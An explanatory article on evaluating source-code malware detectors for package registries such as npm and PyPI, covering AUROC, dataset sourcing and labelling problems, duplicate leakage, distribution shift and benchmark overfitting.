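# Distribution shift and benchmark overfitting in malware detectors trained on source code

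## What source-code malware detectors do and what AUROC measures

A source-code malware detector reads the text of a program and estimates whether the program is malicious. Most malware reaches its victims already compiled, without source code (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security*). The main exception is malware in package registries such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python, which are public collections from which developers install other people's code. Almost anyone can publish there, and most of what they hold is readable source. Registries also suit attackers. For example, when a developer installs an npm package, npm automatically runs any install scripts the package declares, with the developer's privileges.

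To build a detector for such a registry, researchers gather a curated corpus, a collection of malicious and benign code that people have filtered and labelled for research. They train the detector on one part and test it on the rest, and the scores are often close to perfect. *MalGuard* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) combined 9,664 malicious PyPI packages with 10,000 popular benign ones. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, found 98% of the malicious packages, and 98.5% of the packages it flagged were malicious.

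### Capability and purpose

You can rarely tell from a single line of code whether a program is malicious. In Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, the function `child_process.exec` runs a shell command. A build script can use it to compile code, and a reverse shell can use it to give an outsider a command line on the victim's machine. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the gap between capability and intent, because the function call shows what the code can do but not its purpose.

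Install scripts are also an ambiguous sign of malware. Guo and colleagues collected 6,420 malicious npm package versions and found that 72% attack through an install script, but legitimate tools such as *husky* and *prisma* use the same hooks. In 21% of the malicious versions, the whole attack is in the install commands and the JavaScript files contain nothing malicious.

A detector has to infer a program's purpose from combinations of actions and their context. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) locates malicious intent in sequences of behaviour under particular conditions. Reading a computer's name is ambiguous, but reading it, packing it up and sending it to an unfamiliar server is much less so. One detector that Guo and colleagues tested had a detection rate of 3.2% for data collection alone and 79.3% for collection and sending together. Sometimes the deciding context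 is outside the code. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020), a study of compiled programs, gives the example of a request for the phone's contacts, which is suspicious from a torch app but normal from a messaging app.

Two tools in the npm comparison show the extremes of the trade-off between catching malware and avoiding false alarms. Packj, in its static mode, flags any package that uses a function from a list of 56. It caught 98.7% of the malicious versions but also flagged 6,234 of the 7,288 benign packages. GENIE has a rule for data theft that fires only when at least three kinds of system information flow into the same web request. Almost everything GENIE flagged was malicious, but it found only 46% of the malware.

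### From package to verdict

A source-code malware detector takes a package version or a whole repository as input and extracts features from it. A classifier uses those features to compute a score, which the detector compares with a threshold to label the input malicious or benign.

Features differ mainly in how much information about the program they keep. Counts keep the least. SAP, an npm detector from 2023, computes 140 features, and about 65% of them only count file extensions. A syntax tree keeps the nesting of statements and expressions. Cerebro, another 2023 detector, walks the tree to extract a sequence of behaviours and passes it to BERT, an older language model. BERT converts the sequence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. A call graph records which functions call each other, and MalGuard selects its features by ranking functions by how central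 they are in the call graphs of malicious packages.

Newer systems let a large language model read the code itself, usually after some filtering. *MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of 2,147 sensitive built-in functions that execute code, use the network, access files, read private data or encrypt. It finds calls to these functions, combines the syntax tree with control and data flow, and traces back from each call to the code that feeds it. The language model sees only these slices. In one example, the slice connects a function that gathers browser cookies with the request that posts them to a fixed address. The slices are meant to help with the capability problem by giving the model better evidence for telling data theft from an update check.

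A detector can rank packages quite well and still give poor verdicts if its threshold doesn't suit its scores. SocketAI, for example, asks a language model for a score and flags packages above 0.5. It found only 44% of the npm malware. Guo and colleagues, who rebuilt it from its published description, attribute this partly to conservative scoring that left real malware below the threshold.

### Recall, precision and false positives

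Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of malicious samples that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign samples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are malicious. IntelGuard, which has a language model compare code with known malicious examples, flagged about 6,023 of the 6,420 malicious versions and 108 of the 7,288 benign packages. Its recall was therefore 93.8%, its false positive rate 1.5%, and its precision 98.2% (6,023 / 6,131).

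None of these measures means much alone. In a pilot for MalTotal, a language model missed 16.3% of malicious JavaScript repositories when it read them whole and 2.0% when it read slices the researchers had cut by hand. But the pilot contained no benign code, so a model that called everything malicious would have had a miss rate of 0%.

Guo and colleagues ran every tool on the same corpus with default settings, which gives a rough idea of how the choice of evidence plays out:

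| Detector | Evidence it uses | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Packj (static) | list of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 50.4% |
| GuardDog | rules on data flow and install scripts | 89.9% | 97.0% |
| SAP (decision tree) | counts | 65.6% | 99.9% |
| Cerebro | behaviour sequence, embedded | 58.8% | 99.2% |
| ProfMal | behaviour graph | 77.5% | 97.6% |
| SocketAI | language model alone | 44.4% | 98.2% |
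| IntelGuard | language model with known examples | 93.8% | 98.2% |

The values in the precision column come from a corpus in which nearly half the packages are malicious. Precision would be lower in a registry where malware is rare.

### AUROC by hand

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counted as half. Unlike recall, precision and the false positive rate, it does not depend on the threshold.

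Suppose three malicious samples score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three benign samples score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine pairs, and a pair earns 1 if the malicious sample is ahead:

| | Benign 0.6 | Benign 0.3 | Benign 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Malicious 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Malicious 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. If the lowest-scoring malicious sample had scored 0.6 instead of 0.4, it would have tied with a benign sample. That pair would have counted as half, making AUROC 8.5/9, or about 0.94.

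AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. Each of the three benign samples moves the curve one third to the right as the threshold passes it, and the curve's height at that point is the recall reached so far. The heights are 2/3, 1 and 1, so the area is 1/3 × (2/3 + 1 + 1) = 8/9. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves the equality in general for continuous scores. Perfect ordering gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

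*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) derives another form that is easier to interpret. AUROC equals one minus the average false positive rate when the threshold is set at each malicious sample's score in turn. Here the rates are 0, 0 and 1/3, which average 1/9, so the AUROC is 8/9. An AUROC of 0.99 means that, on average, 1% of benign samples score higher than a malicious sample.

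AUROC does not determine which threshold to use. In the example, AUROC is 8/9, but a threshold of 0.65 catches two of the three malicious samples with no false positives, while a threshold of 0.35 catches all three and flags one benign sample.

Sources disagree about whether this makes AUROC misleading when malware is rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls it potentially deceptive because a large number of false positives can still be a small fraction of a huge benign class. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds this criticism unfounded because AUROC measures ranking and was never meant to measure the consequences of errors. The second view seems right about the statistic, but an AUROC of 0.99 can still mislead anyone who takes it to mean there will be few false alarms.

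### What a random split estimates

Let D be the process that produced the corpus, with all its sources, dates, filters and labelling rules, and let s be the scoring function of a trained detector. The AUROC of s on D is

$$A_D(s) = P[s(X^+) > s(X^-)] + \tfrac{1}{2}P[s(X^+) = s(X^-)]$$

where X⁺ is a malicious sample and X⁻ a benign one, both drawn at random from D. Now take a test set of independent draws from D that played no part in building s. Each malicious–benign pair earns 1, ½ or 0, and its expected value is exactly A_D(s). The average over all pairs has the same expected value. Pair-counting on the test set is therefore an unbiased estimate of performance on new draws from D, and a larger test set brings the estimate closer to A_D(s). It does nothing to bring A_D(s) closer to performance on next month's uploads.

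The samples may also not be independent. A malware family is a group of malicious programs that share an origin or a substantial body of code. *MASCOT* (2025), which collected malware source code from GitHub, found that forks of a specimen often contain variants of it. A campaign is a more closely related group, a batch of malicious packages published by one actor, often with nearly identical code under new names. The 6,420 npm versions contained only 5,699 distinct pieces of malicious code, even though many versions had more than one.

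A random split ignores dates, families and sources, so it scatters these relatives across training and test data. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly of compiled Android apps, notes that repeated random splitting is likely to put at least one member of every family into training, whereas a detector in use encounters families that did not exist when it was trained. A random split therefore estimates performance on more samples from the same collection, with the same families and campaigns.

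### Three ways that real use can differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is later applied to. Barbero and colleagues divide it into three kinds, using x for the features and y for the label.

The distribution of inputs, P(x), can change while P(y|x), the probability that code with given features is malicious, stays the same. For example, if a popular library renames its functions, both benign and malicious packages that use it start to look different, and a detector may have had little training on code like this.

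The proportion of malware to benign samples can also change, which is a shift in P(y). If nothing else changes, recall, the false positive rate and AUROC stay the same, because each is calculated within or between the classes, regardless of their sizes. Precision does change with the proportion. When Kan and colleagues removed benign apps from an Android test set, precision rose while recall held steady.

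A change in the mix of malware families in a test set can change a detector's overall recall and AUROC, even if the detector and the families themselves stay the same. For example, a detector with 99% recall on family A and 50% on family B has an overall recall of 94.1% when there are nine A samples for every B sample, but 74.5% when there are equal numbers of each.

Concept drift is a change over time in P(y|x), so that the same features come to imply a different label. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family that looks just like benign software in the chosen features. Researchers disagree on whether new families count as concept drift. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023), also about compiled programs, treats them as a change in the inputs alone. A new family is mostly a change in inputs if it falls in a previously empty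 region of feature space, but it is concept drift if it falls among the benign samples.

The npm evidence includes a case of the second sort. The recall of SAP's decision tree fell from 87% on malware from 2021 to 39% on malware from 2023, as attackers turned to short, plain code that resembled ordinary packages. Guo and colleagues call this "concept convergence" and contrast it with concept drift, by which they seem to mean malware becoming more sophisticated. By the formal definition, however, it is a rather pure example of concept drift.

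Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) observe in *ADAPT* that the three kinds of shift are hard to separate with finite samples, so security researchers tend to call all of them concept drift. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A change in class mix may need only a new threshold, whereas concept drift needs fresh labels and perhaps new features.

### Two kinds of overfitting

In ordinary overfitting, a detector learns incidental features of its training samples and does worse on other samples from the same source, which a properly held-out test reveals. SAP's decision tree was trained on 102 samples, and Guo and colleagues found that it flags little beyond close matches to those samples.

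Benchmark overfitting happens to a whole line of detectors. Researchers try features, read the errors, publish, and build on whatever scored best, until the detectors suit one corpus better than they suit malware. A held-out part of that corpus cannot expose the problem. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, supply a way to take it apart. Let L be the error rate, S the old test set drawn from D, and S′ a new test set drawn from D′:

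$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The terms are, in order, the effect of adapting to the old test samples, the effect of the change in distribution, and sampling error. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one and 11 to 14 on the other. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the later models lost less, even though they had had the most opportunity to adapt. The team concluded that most of the drop came from the change in distribution. In newer work on image and language tasks, adaptation is also usually the smaller problem. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports a real but often small inflation. The distribution term may well be larger for malware than for images, because attackers change their code to evade detectors.

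MalGuard shows how fitting to a corpus can begin before training. Gao and colleagues designed the 132 features behind their near-perfect result after analysing all 9,664 malicious packages, including the test samples. For a second experiment, they rebuilt the features using only packages from 2021 and 2022. XGBoost, another classifier based on decision trees, then had a recall of 80.3% on packages from those years and 53.4% on packages from 2024. Its recall in the original experiment was 98.4%, but the second experiment also used far less training data, so the fall from 80.3% to 53.4% is the fairer measure of the effect of time.

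### What to ask of a score

Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, argues that benchmark accuracy is not a stable estimate of performance in an organisation, and asks researchers to name the population to which a result generalises. For a source-code malware detector, that comes down to these questions, roughly in the order in which it makes sense to ask them:

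1. Where did the malicious and the benign code come from, and how did each sample get its label?
2. Do near-duplicates or other leakage connect the test samples to training or tuning?
3. Could a feature that has nothing to do with malicious behaviour separate the two classes?
4. How does the detector do on code newer than everything in its training data?
5. How does it do on families, sources and programming languages that training left out?
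6. If it relies on a language model, had that model already seen the test samples, or descriptions of them?
7. At a threshold that someone could afford to run, how much malware does it catch in live use, and how many false alarms come with it?

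## Where the code and its labels come from

Researchers get malicious source code mainly from code that malware authors have published or leaked, most of it now on GitHub, and from packages that npm, PyPI and similar registries have removed for being malicious. Published code tends to consist of whole programs, such as viruses, botnets and keyloggers, while registry malware is mostly short JavaScript or Python from real attacks. A detector's good score on one source is therefore weak evidence that it will score well on the other.

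### Published and leaked programs

For *The MalSource Dataset* (2018), Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero spent two years collecting malware source code from virus archives, GitHub, old hacker magazines, forums and file-sharing networks. They inspected, compiled and ran 516 samples, and discarded 60 that were fake or that they could not test. The remaining 456 come from 428 families and date from 1975 to 2016. Few datasets have been checked so carefully, but 318 of the samples are classical viruses and about 61% date from 1995 to 2005. They say that leaked source code is strongly biased towards old viruses, so MalSource is better suited to studying the history of malware than to training a detector for current use.

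For *SourceFinder* (2020), Rokon, Islam and colleagues searched GitHub with 137 keywords, including types of malware and the names of well-known specimens, and gathered 97,375 repositories. A classifier then picked out the malicious ones from words in the title, description, topic tags, README (the introductory text file) and file names. After the team dropped repositories that were not mostly source code, 7,504 remained. The classifier did not read the code, so it could find only repositories that, in the team's words, "want to be found".

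The classifier's precision was 89%, but this was measured only on repositories that three human judges labelled unanimously, so the test leaves out the hardest cases. The figure may also not hold for the full collection. Malware made up 36% of the labelled repositories (313 of 879), yet the classifier flagged only 9% of the full collection (8,644 of 97,375). On the labelled repositories, it detected 86% of the malware and wrongly flagged about 6% of the rest. If both rates held for the full collection, malware would make up about 3.6% of the collection and only about a third of the flagged repositories. That is probably too pessimistic, because many of the other repositories may be easy to recognise as harmless. However, the judges worked from a random sample, and it is unclear why its proportion of malware was so different.

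### What keyword search finds

*MASCOT* is an attempt to combine scale with human review, with 6,032 Windows specimens from GitHub dated November 2000 to February 2025. The team started with keywords from news reports, malware families and general malware vocabulary, and translated them into several languages. For each result, they read the description and README to confirm that the project was malicious and contained real source code. They then used each find to look for more, checking the same author's other repositories and looking through forks, which are copies that other users have made and perhaps changed. They dropped forks that only edited the README or changed parameters, split up repositories that were themselves malware collections, added any new keywords they had found, and searched again.

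This procedure affects what the dataset contains. Keylogger keywords retrieved 29.33% of the specimens, more than any other kind. The team suggests that keyloggers may be the most widespread and longest-lasting category of malware, but the evidence is weak. Keyloggers are a common programming exercise, and people usually call them keyloggers, so a keyword search finds them easily. They are also the largest type in SourceFinder's collection, but that collection came from the same site by much the same method, so it is not independent confirmation.

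The dates also need some care. Most specimens date from 2014 or later, which the team attributes to GitHub's limit of 100 pages of results per search. An odd peak in 2016 consists of programs that share a lot of code with viruses and worms from about 1997 to 2007. The team infers that malware authors were building new variants from old code. A simpler explanation would be that someone uploaded an archive of old malware that year, in which case the dates show when the code was uploaded rather than when it was written.

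### Labels from antivirus reports

A README may be enough to label a program malicious, but it is rarely a reliable guide to its malware family. To identify the family, researchers usually use VirusTotal, which runs a file through more than seventy antivirus engines. The engines use different naming schemes, so *MASCOT* used the programs AVClass2 and ClarAVy to convert the reports into standard labels.

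Antivirus engines mostly judge executables, so source code has to be compiled first. Of the 2,259 specimens in C and C++, 627 came with executables and the team compiled another 766. Because of VirusTotal's limits, they obtained reports for only 1,161 of these 1,393. Of those, 31.7% received a class label, such as worm or ransomware, and only 9.6% received a family label. That is about 111 programs, or 5% of the C and C++ specimens. Anyone who wants to test a detector on unseen families would have to identify most specimens' families some other way.

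Of the submitted executables, 9.9% were not flagged by any antivirus engine, even though their READMEs presented them as malware. The dataset labels them "fully undetectable", which assumes the engines were wrong. Some may well be malware that the engines missed, but others may be unfinished projects or harmless programs whose authors exaggerated, and the reports don't show which are which. Keeping all of them probably adds some false labels, but dropping them would leave only malware that antivirus engines already recognise, which would make the test easier than real use.

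### Code that different kinds of malware share

*MASCOT* also traces how code passes from one specimen to another. It splits the C and C++ programs, including those from MalSource, into functions and compares them using Deckard, a tool that matches the structure of syntax trees and so still works when variables are renamed. Code from viruses and worms written around 2000 reappeared for more than two decades in keyloggers, backdoors and grayware (software that is unwanted but not clearly malicious). One chain links 13 specimens from 1997 to 2025. Another starts with XOR-USB, a 2009 worm whose functions also occur in botnets from 2010 and 2016 and in a remote hacking tool from 2021.

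Some of these matches are probably spurious. When Calleja and colleagues checked Deckard's results on MalSource by hand, 87% of its 7,655 matches were false, because the tool ignores data types and constant values. The later team acknowledges the problem but gives no error rate. One of its examples of reuse is a function called `WinMainCRTStartup`, the standard name for the entry point of many Windows programs, so finding it in several botnets is weak evidence of reuse.

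There is still fairly good evidence of extensive reuse. Calleja and colleagues were left with 984 genuine matches, including 22,709 lines, shared by a worm and a botnet, for disguising a program. Shared bugs also suggest copying. Of the 20 specimens that reuse the most code from the Mydoom worm, 65% contain one particular mistake in measuring the size of data, compared with 7.1% of all the C and C++ specimens. Programs in different categories can therefore contain the same functions, so separating training and test data by category does not fully separate the code.

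### Decompiled code and invented evidence

SBAN is far larger than these datasets. *SBAN* (Jelodar, Meymani and colleagues, 2025) lists 676,151 malicious source files, although its abstract gives 672,000 and another passage gives 541,000. The dataset is meant to offer four views of each program: source code, assembly code (readable machine instructions), the binary and a plain-English description written by a language model.

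Much of this source code is approximate C that the team reconstructed with decompilers, because several of SBAN's components, including MalwareBazaar and BODMAS, supplied only compiled programs. The benign code is original C and C++, so a detector might tell malicious code from benign just by recognising a decompiler's style. Another 468,679 of the malicious files, or 69%, come from xLangKode, the team's own collection, which the paper does not describe for lack of space. Only 13,299 binaries accompany those files, so most of SBAN's malware doesn't have all four views.

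The SBAN team checked its malware with antivirus engines and a language model. Folkertsma's bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *LLM-driven Malware Analysis across Code Representations* (2026), examined the resulting SBAN records from MalwareBazaar, a site where security researchers share malware. In 36% of these records, the source code, the evidence for the label or both were missing. Some had an instruction to paste the code in instead of the code itself, but still had a label and a description of malicious behaviour that a language model had apparently made up. The 36% may be somewhat high, because Folkertsma's filter also rejected source code containing ordinary words such as "here" and "additional".

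Folkertsma then took 500 of the remaining records with a malware label and 500 with a benign label, and used a language model, Qwen3.5 9B, to check whether the code and the evidence justified each label. The model marked 59% of all the labels as wrong, including about 98% of the malware labels. The programs came from a site for sharing malware, so the model probably rejected these labels because a decompiled fragment, sometimes a single function, often contains nothing malicious even when the whole program is malicious. The model was small, and the thesis does not compare its answers with an expert's. It gave the same answer in repeated runs about 99% of the time, but it could be consistently wrong. Even so, the missing code and invented evidence are good reasons to check these labels before using them.

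### Packages removed from registries

Registry datasets started small. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) originally contained 174 malicious packages, gathered by hand from npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, and covering November 2015 to November 2019. That collection has since grown, and MalOSS, another academic dataset, and a public collection from the monitoring company Datadog have added more packages. The largest datasets now merge several others. *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists 23,425 malicious packages drawn from academic datasets, company reports, blogs and social media.

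About 80% of these packages had been reported by only one source, which suggests that each source finds a small share of the malicious packages. It may also partly reflect companies' reluctance to repeat each other's finds. The academic datasets overlap much more. Of the 2,915 packages in one PyPI set, 1,348 were also in Backstabber's Knife Collection. Zhou and colleagues think that academic researchers mostly reuse what companies have found. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) collection, *malicious packages*, draws on Backstabber's Knife Collection, Datadog's set and a large PyPI collection called pypi_malregistry. Good results on several of these datasets are therefore not independent evidence that a detector works.

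Zhou and colleagues had a name but no code for 64% of their packages. Registries delete malicious packages, so researchers look for copies on mirrors, which are servers that duplicate a registry. A package that the registry removes within hours may never reach a mirror. The surviving code therefore probably underrepresents the malware caught fastest, some of which must have been very easy to detect.

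Package labels also don't show which code in a package is malicious. Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Malicious Logic*, examined 370 malicious packages from pypi_malregistry statement by statement and found that only 7.1% of the lines were malicious. A researcher who splits such packages into files or functions and gives each piece the package's label will mark a lot of harmless code as malware.

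### Cleaning the npm benchmark

The npm benchmark that Guo and colleagues used to compare detectors shows how much of a merged dataset can be wrong. They took 5,004 malicious versions from five academic and industry datasets, including Backstabber's Knife Collection, MalOSS and Datadog's set. For another 4,547, they found names in security advisories and recovered the code from mirrors. Then they cleaned the combined set in three steps:

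| Step | Versions removed | Versions left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combine all the sources | | 9,551 |
| Remove duplicate entries | 262 | 9,289 |
| Remove npm's placeholders | 1,502 | 7,787 |
| Remove mislabelled packages after expert review | 1,367 | 6,420 |

When npm removes a malicious package, it replaces it with a placeholder that has the version number 0.0.1-security and contains none of the original code. A detector trained on 1,502 of these placeholders would learn to classify npm's own notices as malware.

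Placeholders and mislabelled packages made up 31% of the 9,289 versions left after removing duplicates. With these included, a perfect detector would have had a recall of 69%, and a detector that learned the labelling mistakes could have scored higher.

Three experts reviewed each of the 7,787 versions left after placeholders were removed, and a package stayed in if at least two of them found a recognisable malicious action. All three agreed on 97.4% of the packages. The review took about 287 expert-hours, or roughly 44 seconds per expert per package. Ryan and colleagues needed 75 to 120 minutes per package for the harder job of marking individual statements.

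The npm reviewers could work so fast because they read only the code that two scanners, GuardDog and Microsoft's OSSGadget, had flagged as containing sensitive operations. If both scanners missed the malicious part of a package, the reviewers could easily have discarded the package as mislabelled. That can't have happened every time, because the final benchmark includes 68 versions in which neither scanner found anything. But nobody knows how many malicious packages the review removed this way.

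### Selection by discovery

All of these datasets have a limitation that no amount of cleaning can fix. A corpus can only contain malware that some tool or analyst has found. Suppose that q is the share of all malware that anyone has found, and that a detector has recall R_found on this part and R_unfound on the rest. Its recall on all malware is then

$$R = q\,R_{\text{found}} + (1-q)\,R_{\text{unfound}}$$

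A test on a corpus can at best estimate a detector's recall on malware that people have already found. If that recall is 95%, but recall on undiscovered malware is 40% and people have found 70% of all malware, the overall recall is 78.5%. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody can use the corpus to measure the share of malware that has been found or the recall on the rest. Most detectors probably have lower recall on undiscovered malware, especially those that look for the same signs as the tools that helped build the corpus.

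In his TU Delft thesis, Folkertsma tested whether a language model recognises malware better in source code or in binary code. To get reliable samples, he kept only malware whose label Qwen3.5 9B had confirmed by reading the source, which left 121 samples out of more than 10,000 records. The same model then recognised malware about twice as often in source code as in binary code. The selection had already favoured programs whose source code looked malicious to this model, though the finding may well hold in general.

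### Did GuardDog find Datadog's samples?

The detectors that researchers test on Datadog's samples include GuardDog, Datadog's own scanner. If GuardDog found those samples, testing it on them is partly circular.

GuardDog found most of the packages in Datadog's *Open-Source Dataset of Malicious Software Packages* (2023), at least in the dataset's early years. The dataset's documentation warns of selection bias because the samples were "mostly identified by a single ruleset (GuardDog)". Datadog has also described running GuardDog continuously on PyPI and checking the results by hand, and a post for OpenSSF's *GuardDog* calls the scanner the "crucial ingredient" in the monitoring that supplies the dataset. The manual check removes false alarms, but it cannot add malware that GuardDog missed. Each version of GuardDog is guaranteed 100% recall on the packages it found. Any other detector's recall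 on these samples partly measures how often it agrees with GuardDog.

Datadog's samples seem to have had little effect on GuardDog's 89.9% recall in the npm benchmark. GuardDog flagged 5,773 of the 6,420 malicious versions, and Guo and colleagues took only 935 versions from Datadog. If all 935 survived the cleaning and GuardDog flagged every one, it flagged 4,838 of the other 5,485, or 88.2%. Datadog's samples would then have raised its recall by less than two points. More of GuardDog's finds may have entered the benchmark through security advisories, though, and the expert review is a bigger worry because it relied on GuardDog to locate suspicious code in every package.

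Datadog's own tests are more exposed to the problem. *Introducing GuardDog 3.0* (2026) describes a nightly evaluation on the company's collection of more than 27,000 malicious packages. The developers sensibly group near-identical packages before sampling from the groups, so one large campaign can't dominate the result. But these are still packages that Datadog found. The new version has different rules, so the test is a good way to check that it still catches what earlier versions caught, but it is a much weaker guide to what they missed. They probably missed quite a lot, since the company says the earlier rules were too narrow and overfit particular examples.

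### A checklist for a dataset's documentation

Most of these problems are manageable if users know about them. The documentation of a malicious-code dataset should cover the following:

- The original source of every sample, and not just the last dataset that it passed through.
- Who or what first flagged the sample, including the name and version of any tool.
- The search keywords, if there were any, and how many samples each one retrieved.
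- The basis for each label, such as a README, an expert's judgement or an antivirus report, with the date of the report and the number of engines that flagged the file.
- Whether the label applies to a whole package, a file or a single function.
- What the reviewers looked at, how often they disagreed and which samples they rejected.
- Whether the code is original or decompiled, and whether a language model wrote any of the fields.
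- Separate dates for when someone wrote, published and discovered the code, as far as anyone knows them. The dates in Datadog's file names, for example, are discovery dates.
- Known authors, campaigns, families and groups of near-duplicates, along with the number of samples that have no family label.
- The number of samples before and after each cleaning step, and the names of packages whose code nobody could recover.
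- Where the benign code came from and how the team chose it.

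## Finding duplicates and other leakage before splitting the data

Leakage is information about the test samples that reaches a detector during training or tuning. In malware corpora, much of it comes from copies that a random split puts in both the training and test data. The detector then only has to recognise code it has already seen, so researchers need to find related samples before they split the data.

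### Kinds of leakage

The simplest leak is an identical file on both sides of the split. Merged datasets tend to contain duplicates because their component datasets draw on the same sources.

Successive versions of one package are slightly harder to spot. An attacker may upload version 1.0.1 after changing only the version number, which changes the archive's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. *MOLOT System Card* (Lopatkin, Mitrofanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for PyPI and npm code. Before training it, the researchers removed malicious projects that differed only by version.

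Near-duplicate packages from one campaign have different names and often differ in details of the code. For *DONAPI*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gathered at least 4,546 malicious npm packages from public datasets, company blogs and their own copy of the registry. Many had similar names and identical payloads, and some differed only in the address they contacted. The team ended up with 1,159. Duplicates probably don't explain the whole reduction, because the team also found packages whose malicious code never ran during installation or import.

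Programs that are otherwise different can also share functions, as *MASCOT* found for malware written decades apart. It is debatable whether this counts as leakage. A detector that recognises an old encryption routine in a new program was trained on part of the test sample, but future malware will reuse old routines too.

A developer can also leak information from the test set while preparing the features. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 candidate features, none related to malice, and the developer keeps those that differ between the classes at the usual 5% significance level. About 500 will pass by chance. If the developer included the test samples in that calculation, the chance differences will partly hold in the test set and the detector will look better than it is. The danger is greatest with many features and few samples. MalGuard also used its test samples when preparing its features,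 but with only 132 features and thousands of packages, chance selection was probably a minor problem.

Normalisation can leak in the same way, for example when a developer rescales each feature by its average and spread over the whole corpus. This usually does less harm, since it doesn't use the labels. The solution to both problems is to calculate everything on the training data and apply it unchanged to the test data.

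Developers leak information about the test set when they use test scores to choose a threshold, a setting or a model. A whole field can do this slowly by reusing one public test set.

Duplicates seem to have received less attention in security than other kinds of leakage. Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, note that Kapoor and Narayanan's general taxonomy of leakage has eight types. A 2022 guide to machine learning in security by Arp and colleagues covers all of them except duplicates.

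### What a twin in training is worth

Call a training sample a twin of a test sample if the two are identical or nearly so. Suppose a cluster contains m copies of the same code, and a random split puts 80% of the corpus in training. For a copy in the test set, each of the other m − 1 copies has about a 0.2 chance of being in the test set too. The chance that at least one is in training is therefore about

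$$1 - 0.2^{\,m-1}$$

This is 80% for a pair and 96% for a cluster of three, so even small clusters nearly always leak.

Now let t be the share of test malware that has a twin, and let r_twin and r_new be the detector's recall on malware with and without one. The reported recall is

$$R = t\,r_{\text{twin}} + (1-t)\,r_{\text{new}}$$

If 80% of the test malware has a twin in the training set, and recall is 99% on twins and 60% on the rest, the reported recall is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 60% = 91%. Recall on new campaigns, which have no twins, would be 31 points lower. In general, the gap is t(r_twin − r_new), where t is the share of test malware with a twin, so duplicates inflate recall a lot only if they are common and the detector does much worse without them.

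Copies can distort a score even when none of them appears in both the training and test sets. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2021) distinguish duplicates within the training set, within the test set, and across the two in *On the Impact of Sample Duplication in Machine-Learning-Based Android Malware Detection*. Duplicates within the training set give the copied code extra weight during training, while those within the test set cause a single success or failure to be counted many times.

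Alam, Bhusal and Rastogi (2024), in *R+R*, found an extreme case in a collection of compiled Android apps. Of the 385 malicious apps from January 2021, 348 had exactly the same features. A detector that recognised only that one pattern would have a recall of 90.4%, and a detector that recognised everything else would have 9.6%. The team trained the same neural network five times from different random starting points. Two of the runs had F1 scores of about 94% for that month, and the other three had between 21% and 25%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.)

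### Ways to compare code

Software engineers divide copied code into four types, which Tereszkowski-Kaminski, Dash and Suarez-Tangil, in *A Study of Malicious Source Code Reuse*, use for malware. Type 1 copies differ only in spacing, layout and comments. Type 2 copies may also have different names and literal values, such as web addresses. In Type 3, someone has added, changed or removed statements. Type 4 covers code that does the same thing but is written differently. Each method of comparison finds some of these and misses others:

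| Comparison | What it finds | What it misses | What it may wrongly merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash of the file | exact copies | any change at all | almost nothing |
| Hash after normalising | Types 1 and 2 | added or removed statements | short scripts that differ only in a command or address |
| Syntax tree | Types 1 and 2, and many of Type 3 | rewritten code, changed encoded payloads | common boilerplate |
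| Call graph | copies whose functions call each other in the same way | payloads that the program decodes while running | small programs with few calls |
| Detector's own features | samples that look identical to the detector | close matches, unless a similarity threshold is used | programs that differ only in something the features ignore |

Normalising means removing the details that vary between copies. A typical script deletes comments, renames variables in a standard way and replaces addresses and long encoded strings with placeholders. Replacing every string is risky because, in a short install script, the command passed to the shell may be the only difference between compiling a library and downloading malware. Replacing both commands with the same placeholder would make a harmless package and a malicious one identical.

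Syntax trees also can't be used to compare packages that don't parse. In one test of the scanner Bandit4Mal, described below, parsing failed 95 times on the malicious packages and 39 times on the benign ones. Dropping these packages would remove more malware than benign code, so it is better to compare them with a simpler method.

The choice of comparison makes a large difference to the number of duplicates. Zhao and colleagues counted distinct samples in three collections of Android malware, all of which identify apps by file hash:

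| Collection | Malicious apps | Distinct main code files | Distinct instruction sequences | Distinct sequences of system calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drebin | 5,560 | 3,559 | 2,859 | 2,646 |
| AMD | 24,553 | 19,205 | 12,863 | 11,735 |
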